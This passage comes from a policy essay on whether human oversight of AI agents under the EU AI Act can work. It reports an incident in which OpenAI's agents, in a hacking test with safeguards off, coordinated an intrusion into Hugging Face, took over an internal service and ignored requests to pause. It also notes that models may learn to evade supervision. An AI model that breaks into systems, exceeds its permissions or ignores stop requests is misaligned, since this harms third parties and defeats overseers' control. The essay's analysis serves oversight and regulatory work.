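No person or company in the table has everything needed to own the outcome. The language model company could fix the fault by restoring the old version, but it doesn't know about the fault, and no applicant will complain to it. The recruiter knows that something is wrong and is likely to take much of the blame, but she can only stop everything.

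As Nannini and colleagues point out, one company can be both provider and deployer. If the employer had assembled the orchestrator itself, it would have the authority and the means to change the orchestrator's software. But it still wouldn't know about the new version of the language model unless the model's developer told it.

### The gap between the companies

Gardhouse and colleagues describe a "many-hands problem", in which no participant has a complete view of the risks or full responsibility for them. They find that the AI Act divides oversight among participants but leaves gaps between their duties. Providers must design oversight measures, but in their reading deployers have no clear duty to implement them. Model companies don't have to disclose enough for either providers or deployers to oversee an agent well.

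The disclosure problem arises because Article 14 requires the scoring company, as the provider, to help the recruiters interpret results, notice failures and understand the system's limits. To do this, the company needs detailed information about a language model it did not build. The Act requires providers of general-purpose models to give businesses that build on them the information those businesses need to comply, but Gardhouse and colleagues consider these disclosure rules too general for hands-on oversight of agents.

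But more disclosure would not have prevented this fault. Gardhouse and colleagues acknowledge that a model company cannot fully anticipate risks that arise only when someone connects its model to particular tools. Even a long report on the new version could have left out "Diplom", because the language model company did not know that a scoring model would treat the translation differently. The scoring company needed advance notice of the release and time to test the two models together.

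For the most advanced models, companies can also follow the EU's voluntary code of practice on general-purpose AI. Companies that follow it must assess the risk of loss of control, and the code lists the ability to evade human oversight as one source of risk. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, however, it does not discuss specific controls for agents, such as a model-level emergency stop.

The database host and the email service have even fewer duties under the Act, because they provide neither a general-purpose model nor an AI system. Gardhouse and colleagues consider such suppliers perhaps the most difficult part of the many-hands problem. The Act affects them mainly through their contracts with the provider. The EU's AI Office may draft voluntary model terms for these contracts.

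Regulators can assemble a fuller picture than any of the companies can. In Principle's *Human oversight of AI systems* lists supervisory authorities, alongside providers and deployers, among those with a role in oversight under the Act. Gardhouse and colleagues describe the authorities' extensive powers to demand documents and datasets, inspect premises and, under certain conditions, examine source code. But an authority would normally get involved after the applicants had been rejected. When a provider investigates a serious incident, the Act does not specifically require it to report its findings, so other employers using a system with the same fault might never hear about it.

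### The case that the gap is small

The Act places stricter duties on deployers than Gardhouse and colleagues suggest. Article 13 requires the provider's instructions for use to include the oversight measures, and Article 26(1) requires the deployer to take appropriate measures to follow those instructions. If the scoring company's instructions require a recruiter to release each batch of messages, the employer can't simply ignore that requirement. Gardhouse and colleagues reply that a general duty to follow instructions does not clearly extend to setting up complex oversight mechanisms. Their reply is somewhat persuasive when the instructions are vague, but barely persuasive when they are this specific.

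The duties to monitor and suspend also help, because they apply even when nobody knows the cause. Once the recruiter has reason to think that using the system as instructed presents a risk, the employer must suspend use and inform the scoring company. Neither she nor the employer has to know anything about German degree titles. Gardhouse and colleagues describe the monitoring duty as "passive observation", which understates it, because the employer must also stop using the product.

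The employer may also have the evidence that the scoring company needs. Article 26(6), on the European Commission's page, requires deployers to keep a system's automatic logs for at least six months, "to the extent such logs are under their control". The orchestrator's log would contain the word "diploma" in the text sent to the scoring model, and an engineer who compared that text with the CV could find the fault within an hour. The duty does not cover the language model company's own logs, because the employer does not control them.

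Lawmakers have also narrowed the disclosure gap. Article 25(4) already required written agreements between the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers. The amended text, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces, adds "AI model" to the list of items those suppliers provide, so the requirement now expressly covers the language model. Suppliers of free and open-source tools are exempt, but suppliers of general-purpose models are not, even if their models are open-source.

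An agreement suits the invented fault better than a general disclosure rule because it can deal with one particular use. The scoring company could ask for two weeks' notice of each new version and continued access to the old one while it runs tests. A small scoring company may not have the bargaining power to get these terms from a very large model company, and the employer is not a party to the agreement. But if the scoring company can't get terms that let it comply, it may not lawfully sell the orchestrator for hiring.

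The opposing reading is largely right about the provider and the deployer if the instructions are specific. It is only partly right about the model company upstream. The Act now requires that company to agree to something, but what it agrees to depends on how well the scoring company negotiates.

### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

Even a company that runs everything itself may not realise that an agent is its own. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities internally, with some safeguards switched off, when its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. The incident shows how long it can take to connect an agent's actions with the organisation responsible. It is not evidence that Articles 14 and 26 fail, because the test was not a regulated high-risk use like hiring.

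METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), carried out with a researcher from Redwood Research, counted more than 70,000 messages and files that about 1,200 agents exchanged on an improvised message board. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack.

Some people at OpenAI knew about parts of this well before the attack. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal team saw an agent using an earlier message board in late May. The company's technical report gives most of the later dates:

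| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert. Responders link it to agents using a message board in a hacking test, and on-call staff advise that the test need not stop. |
| 5 July | OpenAI investigates an outage and finds that agents have taken over an internal service. The leaders handling the response do not know how significant the message board is. |
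| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests. |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that it has detected and responded to an intrusion. |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the intrusion affected OpenAI's data. |
| 19 July | Another alert leads OpenAI to investigate its own agents. |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence connecting its agents to the intrusion and informs Hugging Face. |

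Perez's four-day figure for tracing the attack is counted from Hugging Face's announcement. OpenAI traced the attack a week after the intrusion ended.

Hugging Face did not need to know whose agents they were to defend itself. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company removed the intruder, replaced the stolen credentials and used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. The company had also informed the police, though it still did not know which language model was behind the attack. OpenAI (2026) confirmed that Hugging Face had stopped the activity on its systems before the two companies' teams began working together.

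But Hugging Face could protect only its own systems. Stopping the agents at their source was up to OpenAI, and between 13 and 19 July the agents turned back to OpenAI's internal network. The connection became clear only when the two companies compared their findings. OpenAI had found stolen Hugging Face credentials, and Hugging Face recognised two of them as ones it had already replaced. Hugging Face had also found the network name of an OpenAI service during its own investigation.

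Looking for one responsible agent would not have helped much, because the agents divided the work among themselves. METR estimates that one coordinator sent about 10% of all assignments during its active periods. Nine of 30 randomly sampled agents had received work from this coordinator, directly or through other agents. The agents developed their own conventions for naming an "owner" or calling a "STOP", but these did not always work. In one message that OpenAI published, an agent complained that others had ignored requests to pause.

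METR's evidence about the agents is much better than the public evidence about the people involved. Its investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, although they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse them and acknowledge that the agents doing the analysis were often unreliable. Their remit did not cover OpenAI's response, so the account of which employees knew what, and when, comes only from OpenAI.

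Once OpenAI had traced the attack, there was little doubt that it was responsible, because it ran the models, the test and the machines. The delay arose because different teams knew different things and did not put them together. In the hiring run, by contrast, a rejected applicant knows at once which employer to complain to, but the cause of the rejection may lie with a company she has never heard of.

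### Blaming the person nearest the machine

On-call staff advised on 27 June that the test could continue, and it would be easy to blame them for what followed. OpenAI does not single them out, and acknowledges that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Other organisations may blame staff in the same position. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the human operator of an automated system often takes the blame for failures they had limited control over.

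The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, but a moral crumple zone protects the technology and the company behind it at the operator's expense. One of Elish's cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots had to fly by hand at high altitude, which they had rarely practised. They made serious mistakes, but Elish argues that the design of the automation helped put them in that position.

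The similar term "liability sponge" describes a person who is there to absorb legal liability. In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), the legal scholars Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price distinguish several purposes the law may have for putting a person into an automated process, including correcting errors, treating people with dignity and bearing responsibility. They argue that lawmakers should be clear about which purpose they intend, because a person well placed to serve one may be badly placed to serve another. The recruiter's signature on the run makes it easy to hold somebody responsible, but it doesn't help her notice a mistranslated degree.

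One argument for human oversight in the literature, according to *Better together*, is that assigning it to natural persons can create accountability where an AI system itself has no legal liability. The paper finds that the AI Act only partly puts this and other aims of oversight into practice. According to the crumple-zone argument, having someone to hold to account is worth little if that person could not have prevented the harm.

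A chapter by the legal scholar Melanie Fink, summarised by Universiteit Leiden (2026), organises the Act's requirements for effective oversight around the overseer's authority, her understanding of the system and her working environment. These three factors are useful for judging when blame is fair. In the invented case, the recruiter had the authority to halt the run. She could not have understood the fault before the checker flagged the 30 applicants, because she saw only low scores. Whether her environment was good enough depends on how much time the employer gave her and whether it rewarded her for speed.

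So blaming her for the first few wrong scores would be unfair. But if she confirmed that all 30 were wrong and still released the rejections to finish before lunch, she would deserve much of the blame, because the crumple-zone argument does not apply to people who had real control and failed to use it.

The argument is also limited as a criticism of the AI Act, because the Act does not make the recruiter answerable for the outcome. Any penalty would have to come from her employer or another law. Elish's cases show how an operator can end up with the blame, but she chose them to illustrate the pattern, so they don't show how common it is. They are still a good reason not to assume that the person named on an oversight form could have prevented a failure.

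### When two people have to agree

The Act relies on one overseer except in remote biometric identification, where Article 14(5) requires two people to have "separately verified and confirmed" a match before the deployer acts on it. Under Recital 73, these people may come from more than one organisation, so the drafters did consider dividing oversight between companies.

The word "separately" is important. Suppose each of two police officers wrongly confirms 20% of false matches. If they judge independently, they will both confirm only 4% of false matches (0.2 × 0.2). If the second officer sees the first one's answer and always agrees, the figure stays at 20%.

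Requiring both officers to agree also means missing more true matches. If each officer independently rejects 10% of true matches, together they miss 19% (1 − 0.9 × 0.9). Requiring agreement is probably still worthwhile when a false match could lead to an innocent person's arrest, but it would be a bad choice if missing a true match were more dangerous.

Police and border forces are obvious users of this technology, but according to the text on the European Commission's page, Union or national law can exempt them where the rule is considered "disproportionate". The Act's clearest example of shared oversight could therefore rarely apply in the settings where people can lose their liberty because of a mistake.

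Applying the same rule to hiring would take 120 hours of work, because two people would each have to spend three minutes on each of the 1,200 outcomes. The employer has two reviewers and would need 30 to finish in four hours. The rule suits face recognition better because the system produces one match at a time, and the deployer can wait for two people to check it before acting.

Two recruiters would also miss the same thing, since both would see a low score but not the word "diploma". A recruiter and an engineer from the scoring company would make a better pair, because the recruiter knows what a Diplom is and the engineer knows how the model scores it. Recital 73 allows for such a pairing in biometric checks, but the Act doesn't require it for hiring.

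Even when two people confirm a decision, neither owns the system that proposed it. Each may check less carefully because the other is checking too. The two-person rule is best understood as protection against one person's mistake, and it doesn't settle who should answer for a mistake they both make.

### Responsibility without control

A lawyer might object that this asks too much of the law, which often holds people responsible for things they do not fully control. If a delivery driver carelessly hits a cyclist while working, the driver's employer usually has to pay, and the cyclist doesn't have to find out which manager could have prevented the crash. Employers can choose and train their staff, they profit from the work, and they can insure against accidents. Anat Lior (2020) and Mihailis Diamantis (2023), both cited by Gardhouse and colleagues, apply this model of liability to AI.

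The objection is largely right about compensation. The employer in the hiring run chose the orchestrator, benefits from it and sends the rejections in its own name, so it should not escape responsibility by blaming four suppliers. European discrimination law would not excuse it merely because software produced the result.

Data protection law also handles the many-hands problem well. Under Article 82 of the GDPR, if several companies are involved in the same processing and are responsible for the damage it causes, each is liable to the victim for the whole amount. The company that pays can recover the others' shares from them. A company avoids liability only if it proves it was in no way responsible for what caused the damage. An applicant whose loss comes from unlawful processing can therefore claim from the employer alone, and the companies can settle responsibility for the translation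 among themselves.

Other liability rules fit less well. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026, makes manufacturers liable for defective software without proof of fault. But it covers only injury, damage to property and loss of data, so an applicant who has only lost the chance of an interview would get nothing. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that the AI Act gives individuals no right to sue, so she could not sue under that either.

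The comparison with employees is also limited, because an employer has less control over a language model than over a driver. A manager can tell the driver to slow down, send the driver on a course or take away the van keys. The employer can't retrain the model, and the company that runs it can replace it overnight. That company therefore looks more like an independent contractor, and people who hire contractors are generally not liable for the contractors' carelessness. The employee analogy doesn't settle whether the employer should be liable, but there are good reasons for legislators to impose that liability anyway.

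Human oversight also has a different purpose from liability. Oversight under Article 14 is meant to prevent or minimise harm while the system is in use, and a liability payment a year later comes too late to do that. Liability helps indirectly, because an employer that expects to pay for wrong rejections will insist on notice of new model versions and on suppliers it can reach quickly. If the employer hasn't arranged these things before the run, being liable will not help it correct the 30 scores that afternoon.

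The law can therefore reasonably make one company answer to the applicant for the outcome, but not the recruiter, because she controls only the stop button and the messages she is holding. To correct the scores, she needs the employer to have a contact at the scoring company, and the scoring company to have one at the language model company.

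## What can replace an assumption that fails

A contact at each supplier would help the recruiter get the 30 scores corrected, but she would still have only 4.8 seconds to stop a message and would still not know what a score of 48 measures. Standards bodies, regulators and scholars have proposed more substantial changes. Each drops an assumption about the machine or the overseer, but most depend more heavily on another assumption.

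### The draft European standard

The AI Act leaves much of the technical detail to harmonised standards, which the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC write. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission checks each finished standard against the Act and, if it reflects the law accurately, has a reference to it published in the Official Journal. Providers who follow the standard then have a "presumption of conformity", which means authorities presume that they meet the requirements the standard covers. A provider may comply another way, but then has to defend its own interpretation of "effectively".

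The draft standard on human oversight is prEN 18229-3. In February 2026, Part 1 of the series still covered oversight, along with logging and transparency, according to *Human oversight for high‑risk AI systems* (2026), an article from VDE, the German electrical engineering association. By 11 March there was a separate Part 3, which ISS's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), an entry in the Serbian standards catalogue, lists as "Transparency and human oversight". According to DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), DIN, Germany's standards body, published the draft on 7 August with only human oversight in the title and invited comments until 7 October.

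DIN sells the draft and gives away only its table of contents. The headings show which topics the draft covers, but not what it requires:

| Assumption | Headings in DIN's contents list that bear on it |
|---|---|
| A stopped system is safe and outputs can be reversed | "Reverse"; "Safe state transition" |
| A person has time to intervene | "Reaction timeframe"; "Technical infeasibility of real-time human intervention"; "Overload and conflict" |
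| A person can understand the output | "Output interpretation support for designated persons"; "Testing for automation bias" |
| Somebody owns the task of oversight | "Review of oversight assignments"; "Conditions for deployer-implemented measures and documentation" |

The heading on technical infeasibility matters most for agents because it shows that the drafters considered cases in which nobody can step in during the run, though it doesn't show what they decided. A clause under that heading could require the provider to delay the effects of the agent's actions, let software stop the run, or keep the product off the market.

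The draft also has separate headings for retrospective review, alert-triggered intervention and continuous monitoring. A standard that let a hiring agent's provider rely on retrospective review alone would remove the problem of time, but applicants could be harmed before anyone reviewed the agent's decisions. Nannini and colleagues argue that retrospective review is not enough for irreversible actions, such as emailing third parties, if the provider's risk assessment finds the remaining risk unacceptable.

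No heading mentions agents, orchestrators or a provider's suppliers, though the text under a general heading could cover them. According to DIN's project page, the main audience is organisations that put AI systems on the market or into service, which does not include an email service that holds thirty scheduled rejections.

In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC (2025) adopted an exceptional procedure for delayed AI standards. If the public enquiry goes well, they skip the final vote and save the comments for the next version. If Part 3 takes this route, a complaint that it neglects agents would have to wait for that version. Standards can still complete the whole process. The tracker Digital Policy Alert lists a related standard on quality management as applying since 14 October 2026, after the Commission published its decision. For the oversight standard, the useful deadline is 2 December 2027,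 when Article 14 starts to apply to hiring.

### The EDPS checklist

The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* follows up its 2025 list of flawed assumptions with items that an organisation can tick or leave blank. The EDPS wrote it for EU institutions as a self-assessment and warns that it is not a formal compliance tool. Nothing stops a private employer from using it, and several items would change the hiring run:

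- Operators have a maximum workload for each shift and do no other tasks while overseeing.
- They have "stop-the-line" authority to halt the whole system if they suspect a systemic problem, without risk of reprisal.
- The organisation measures their average reaction time.
- It samples the decision logs at a set rate, such as 10%, and includes both positive and negative outcomes.
- It reviews the oversight procedure whenever the system is updated.

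A workload limit would have exposed the staffing problem before the run began, because no realistic quota would let two people review 1,200 outcomes in four hours. Reviewing even a 10% sample, or 120 outcomes, takes six of their eight combined hours. The rule about updates fits the mistranslated "Diplom" particularly well, but it works only if the language model company tells someone when it releases a new version.

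The checklist drops the assumption that appointing someone as an overseer makes them capable of the job. The EDPS treats capability as something to build and measure. This approach still depends on overseers being able to recognise an error when they have the time, rest and authority to look for it.

The EDPS suggests tracking how often operators override the system, but DLA Piper's *Human Oversight in Automated Decision-Making* (2026) points out that almost no overrides could mean either that the system performs excellently or that operators rely on it too much. The override rate is therefore much more useful alongside a measure of how often operators catch planted errors.

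The EDPS makes its most demanding recommendation in the introduction to its checklist. It says that if a system needs frequent human intervention to avoid harmful outcomes, an institution should not put it into production until the institution has dealt with the risks. The EDPS gives no figure for "frequent". But under the earlier assumptions, about one application in ten contains a serious error, and it would be hard to argue that a system needing that many corrections is ready. The employer should fix the extraction and scoring tools before it hires more reviewers.

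### Limits outside the model

Recital 73 describes constraints that the system cannot override, which can prevent some errors without relying on an overseer to notice them. An instruction to the model is not such a constraint, because the model might ignore it for either of two reasons that Nannini and colleagues give. The model may have learned to evade supervision from training texts that describe people and organisations doing so. Developers may also have trained it by trial and error in a setting that rewarded evasion, even if nobody intended that.

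The limit therefore has to be in the software the agent acts through. An agent that summarises email needs permission to read the inbox, so the interface should give it no functions for sending or deleting messages. Nannini and colleagues also recommend issuing credentials only for the action the agent is about to take, and authorising each tool call separately. With these controls, the agent that deleted PocketOS's database would not have found a token for the whole account on the user's machine.

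A hiring agent has to send email, so its limits need to be more specific. The employer could route every message through a program that accepts only one message per applicant, chosen from two approved texts, and only if the text matches the applicant's score. Then it would not matter whether the orchestrator obeyed instructions.

These limits still depend on the assumption that a harmful action looks different from a permitted one. A survey of attacks on agents, cited by Nannini and colleagues, found that current defences do not prevent an agent from doing harm with permissions it legitimately holds. The rejection of the woman with 119 points is an example that involves no attacker, and the program would allow it.

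### Holding one branch while the others run

Companies have a reason to hold few actions, because each hold can stop all the actions after it. In the earlier example, if the whole run had to wait while somebody reviewed the 237 flagged applications, it would take almost twelve hours longer, and the employer would be tempted to raise the monitor's threshold.

Nannini and colleagues propose software that traces which planned actions depend on which others. When a person holds an action, the software suspends only the actions that need its result and lets the rest continue. Once the person decides, the software checks the waiting actions against current conditions before carrying them out. In the hiring run, holding one applicant's message would also hold the closing of her file, while the other 963 unflagged applications finished on time. If she withdrew her application while the message was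 held, the final check should detect the withdrawal.

This drops the assumption that human review has to move at the same speed as the agent. It still requires enough reviewers for the held cases, and they must be able to recognise a bad action. The software also has to track which decisions depend on each other, which is hard. For example, if the employer has only 200 interview slots and fills them in order of score, the outcome for each applicant near the cut-off depends on the outcomes for the others. The software then has to reserve a slot for each held invitation, or a correct decision will come too late to help.

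The same fault can also affect branches that exchange no data. When a recruiter holds 30 applicants with foreign degrees, the software doesn't link them to the next German applicant, so it carries on and mistranslates another "Diplom". Selective holding suits doubts about one case. If the recruiter suspects a common cause, she needs to hold every case of that type or stop the run.

Nannini and colleagues also propose setting the level of oversight for each action just before it happens, based on both the type of action and live signs of trouble, such as a credit score close to the lender's threshold. They write that no existing enforcement software does this to the standard they think Article 14 requires.

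### Moving human judgement ahead of the run

*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* goes further and places most of the human work before and after the run. The person in charge first writes a "normative agenda", a document that sets out the terms on which the agent may act. It has four kinds of content, shown here with invented examples for the hiring run:

| Content of the agenda | Example |
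|---|---|
| Purposes | Find the applicants who can do the job best, even if that takes longer |
| Authorisation boundaries | Score any complete CV, but never reject an applicant on an incomplete one |
| Considerations | A foreign degree counts as much as its domestic equivalent |
| Escalation triggers | Hold all messages if one group's invitation rate is less than half of another's |

The agent then works within these terms. Afterwards, the person compares the agent's actions with the agenda, finds what she left out of it, and revises it for the next run.

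The paper's example of an email agent shows why the last stage matters. Over a week, the agent declines meetings on behalf of a research group leader. Each refusal is reasonable on its own, but most affect students who want supervision, because students tend to ask at short notice. The leader had never written down that students come first, and she discovers this commitment only when she sees the pattern of refusals. An employer could discover from a similar pattern that it had never specified how to treat a foreign degree.

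Anticipatory oversight drops the assumption that a person can follow the run and interrupt it in time, except when an escalation trigger alerts her. It instead needs people who can say in advance what matters and who later read the records. The software must support an agenda that can include reasons with exceptions, let a person see patterns across many actions, and put revisions into effect quickly. According to the paper, the record of deployed agents suggests that they do not currently meet these conditions, and the right response is to defer high-risk deployments until they do.

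If the employer learns about foreign degrees from rejections in the first run, it can revise the agenda for the next one, but the applicants it has already rejected get no benefit. The paper suggests testing a draft agenda in simulated runs, which the employer could do with last year's applications. The employer could also compare the outcomes with the agenda before it releases any messages.

The paper lists an "illusion of control" among the objections. An employer could write an impressive agenda, schedule inspections and change nothing, which the paper calls oversight theatre. The framework cannot prevent this, but makes it easier to detect. A regulator could ask the employer for one revision that resulted from an inspection. If there have been twenty runs and no revisions, probably nobody is reading the records.

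Responsibility also becomes somewhat clearer. The person who wrote the agenda answers for what it left out and for whether she inspected the results, while the provider answers if the software failed to follow a reasonable agenda. Answering here means owing an explanation, even if nobody is at fault. This is fairer to a recruiter than making her answer for 1,200 outcomes. But the paper's account covers only one person supervising one or more agents. It excludes cases in which several people share oversight, an institution is in charge, or agents negotiate with one another. The hiring run has an employer and two recruiters, so it falls outside the account.

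Writing the agenda would fit within the employer's duties under Article 26, but it is unsettled whether an agenda would count as a "substantial modification" of the system. If it did, the employer would become the provider under Article 25, and a careful employer would then have more duties than one that accepted the default settings.

### Perez's two layers

Perez gives up the idea of a single stop button, but his first layer of reform is still meant to ensure that people can stop a dangerous system. His second layer limits the damage when they fail to.

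In the first layer, every company that controls a halt site would have a legal duty to maintain a working means of stopping there and to use it when ordered. Before deployment, they would need an interruption plan that binds all of them. The scoring company would have to be able to cancel the batch of fifty CVs, and the email service to withdraw the thirty scheduled rejections. Each would also have to check who was giving the order. For ordinary systems, this is the most useful of Perez's proposals because it would require the companies to act on the recruiter's command to stop. It would not make her give that command, and in his incident data an available stop often went unused.

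Perez also discusses processors that run only while somebody keeps renewing their authorisation, so the system stops if nobody acts. The employer could similarly give the orchestrator credentials that expire every fifteen minutes. If both recruiters left the room just after a renewal, a fault could affect 75 applicants before the orchestrator lost access. The weakness is that someone who has to renew the credentials sixteen times in four hours could easily start clicking automatically. Perez notes of the processors that everything depends on who renews the authorisation and on what evidence.

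For emergencies, he would let a public agency order cloud companies, model hosts and operators of the gateways that carry tool calls to interrupt a particular activity, but only to avert serious, imminent harm. The agency would have to give reasons, limit disruption to other users, set the conditions for restarting and name who certifies that they are met. The order would expire after a short period unless renewed, and affected companies could get a prompt review. These safeguards are worth having, since the US government disclosed no specific national-security finding when it ordered Anthropic to restrict two models in June 2026. The power would rarely help job applicants, because wrongful rejections are unlikely to qualify as serious, imminent harm, and the agent would probably finish its run before an official could review the case.

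An agency also needs evidence that something is wrong, and most of that evidence now comes from the company it regulates. Perez proposes three changes to the AI Act. Deployers would get access to the provider's testing and validation procedures. They would report serious incidents to the provider and the authority at the same time, rather than to the provider first. The authority would have to evaluate a system when a deployer presents credible evidence of a problem, and give a reasoned decision by a deadline. An employer with 30 mis-scored applications could then insist on an answer. Perez would also give outside evaluators enforceable rights to inspect models and contest the developer's findings. The Act's existing scientific panel can raise an alert about a general-purpose model, but it cannot compel access on its own.

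The second layer gives up the assumption that the stop will work. Perez would require four kinds of backup:

- Physical equipment under an agent's control would have a manual stop that anyone present could use.
- Hospitals, banks and utilities would have to sustain a minimum service during an AI-related interruption.
- Certain actions, such as transfers and deletions, would become final only after an interval.
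- Institutions would keep copies of essential records where the agent cannot reach them.

For the employer, this means keeping the original applications where the orchestrator cannot access them and having a way to finish without it. If the run stops halfway, judging the other 600 applications by hand at three minutes each would take each recruiter 15 hours, which is inconvenient but feasible. The second layer still relies on lawmakers to identify in advance which services and actions need protection. A delay before an action becomes final also helps only if someone uses it to review the action.

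### American bills

American lawmakers have proposed some of these powers. Perez discusses two bills from 2026 and an influential predecessor, none of which had become law when he published his article in early October:

| | AI Kill Switch Act (Congress, 2026) | PAUSE Act (California, 2026) | S.B. 1047 (California, 2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must be able to stop | Developers above a threshold of computing power and revenue | Operators of companion chatbots | Developers of the models it covers, and some operators of computing clusters |
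| What stops | A model's output, access to it, a pattern of use or the whole system | The chatbot's replies to one user | Training, the model and all versions the developer controls |
| Trigger | An order from the Secretary of Homeland Security after a defined incident | A second credible sign of crisis within 72 hours | Conditions that the developer sets in advance |
| Status | Referred to a House subcommittee | Not enacted | Vetoed in September 2024 |

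The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced on 23 July 2026, is the first American proposal to give a public authority power over a running AI system. A company would have 48 hours to ask for reconsideration of an order, but would have to obey it in the meantime. The Secretary would have five days to decide, and the company could then go to court. The company would also have to preserve the model and its operating data for investigators. The bill falls short of Perez's proposal because it applies only after an incident, does not cover cloud companies or gateways, and sets no time limit or conditions for restarting. It will lapse if it has not passed when the current Congress ends in January 2027.

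The PAUSE Act is much narrower but specifies in more detail how the chatbot is stopped. Software would silence it at a defined moment, so no person would have to notice the danger in time. A human moderator would then review the conversation and decide what to do, though a user in crisis would depend on how quickly the moderator responded. The moderator would work for the operator, so the company would still decide whether the chatbot resumes.

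Other state laws provide for government oversight without authorising anyone to halt a model. California and New York require developers of the most advanced models to report certain incidents, including some in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls. Connecticut will run a pilot from 2027 to 2030 in which the state may approve up to five independent organisations to verify AI models. Participation is voluntary. None of these measures would help the two recruiters much, since their system is neither a companion chatbot nor an obvious catastrophic risk.

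### Keeping the system off the market

If no substitute makes oversight effective, the remaining option is the strict reading of Article 14, under which a high-risk system cannot be sold unless oversight is effective, however useful the system is. This reading takes the word "effectively" in paragraph 1 literally and puts the burden on the company that can redesign the product. Without it, a provider could cite an agent's speed and complexity to justify weaker oversight, although they are the reasons the applicants need protection.

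Nannini and colleagues give the best-developed version of the argument, which separates three kinds of change in an agent's behaviour after launch. Choosing among documented tools is part of the design, if the provider tested and assessed it. Learning from new data after launch may require a fresh assessment. The hardest case is unplanned drift, such as when an agent combines its tools in new ways or accumulates memories that alter how it works. A provider that cannot detect such drift cannot show that the system in use is still the one it assessed, so Nannini and colleagues conclude that these agents fail the Act's requirements.

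The conclusion is narrower than a ban on agents. Providers can make drift traceable by keeping dated records of the agent's tools, memory and rules, and by comparing its current behaviour with the behaviour they assessed. Records that also covered model versions would show an engineer that the language model had changed the night before the scores for foreign degrees fell. Nannini and colleagues also accept that how much human intervention Article 14 requires depends on the risk left after other safeguards.

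The strict reading excludes safe systems whose providers cannot prove they are safe. Nannini and colleagues acknowledged in April 2026 that nobody had published adequate methods for evaluating drift when several agents work together. The Digital Omnibus has since postponed the deadlines, which gives providers of hiring systems some time to develop such methods. The strict reading could also favour the largest AI companies, because a company that runs the model, the orchestrator and the email service itself would find it much easier to demonstrate effective oversight than one that depends on four suppliers.

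Keeping an agent off the market doesn't remove errors from hiring decisions. Somebody still has to read 1,200 applications, and tired recruiters make mistakes and have prejudices. A regulator who compares the agent with a perfect process will ban too much. But Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee the agent, even if it makes fewer errors than the average recruiter. A lower average error rate is little help to an applicant who was wrongly rejected when nobody could have caught the mistake.

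The strict reading is the better interpretation of the text, provided that regulators judge the whole arrangement in which the agent works. An orchestrator that emails each result at once would fail, but it might pass if it held its messages overnight, sent them through a program that enforced the threshold, and had suppliers who were bound to stop on request. The employer would then face a day's delay and some harder negotiations. An agent that prioritises emergency calls cannot wait overnight, so its provider would have to rely on built-in limits and automatic stops, and the strict reading might keep the agent off the market for years.
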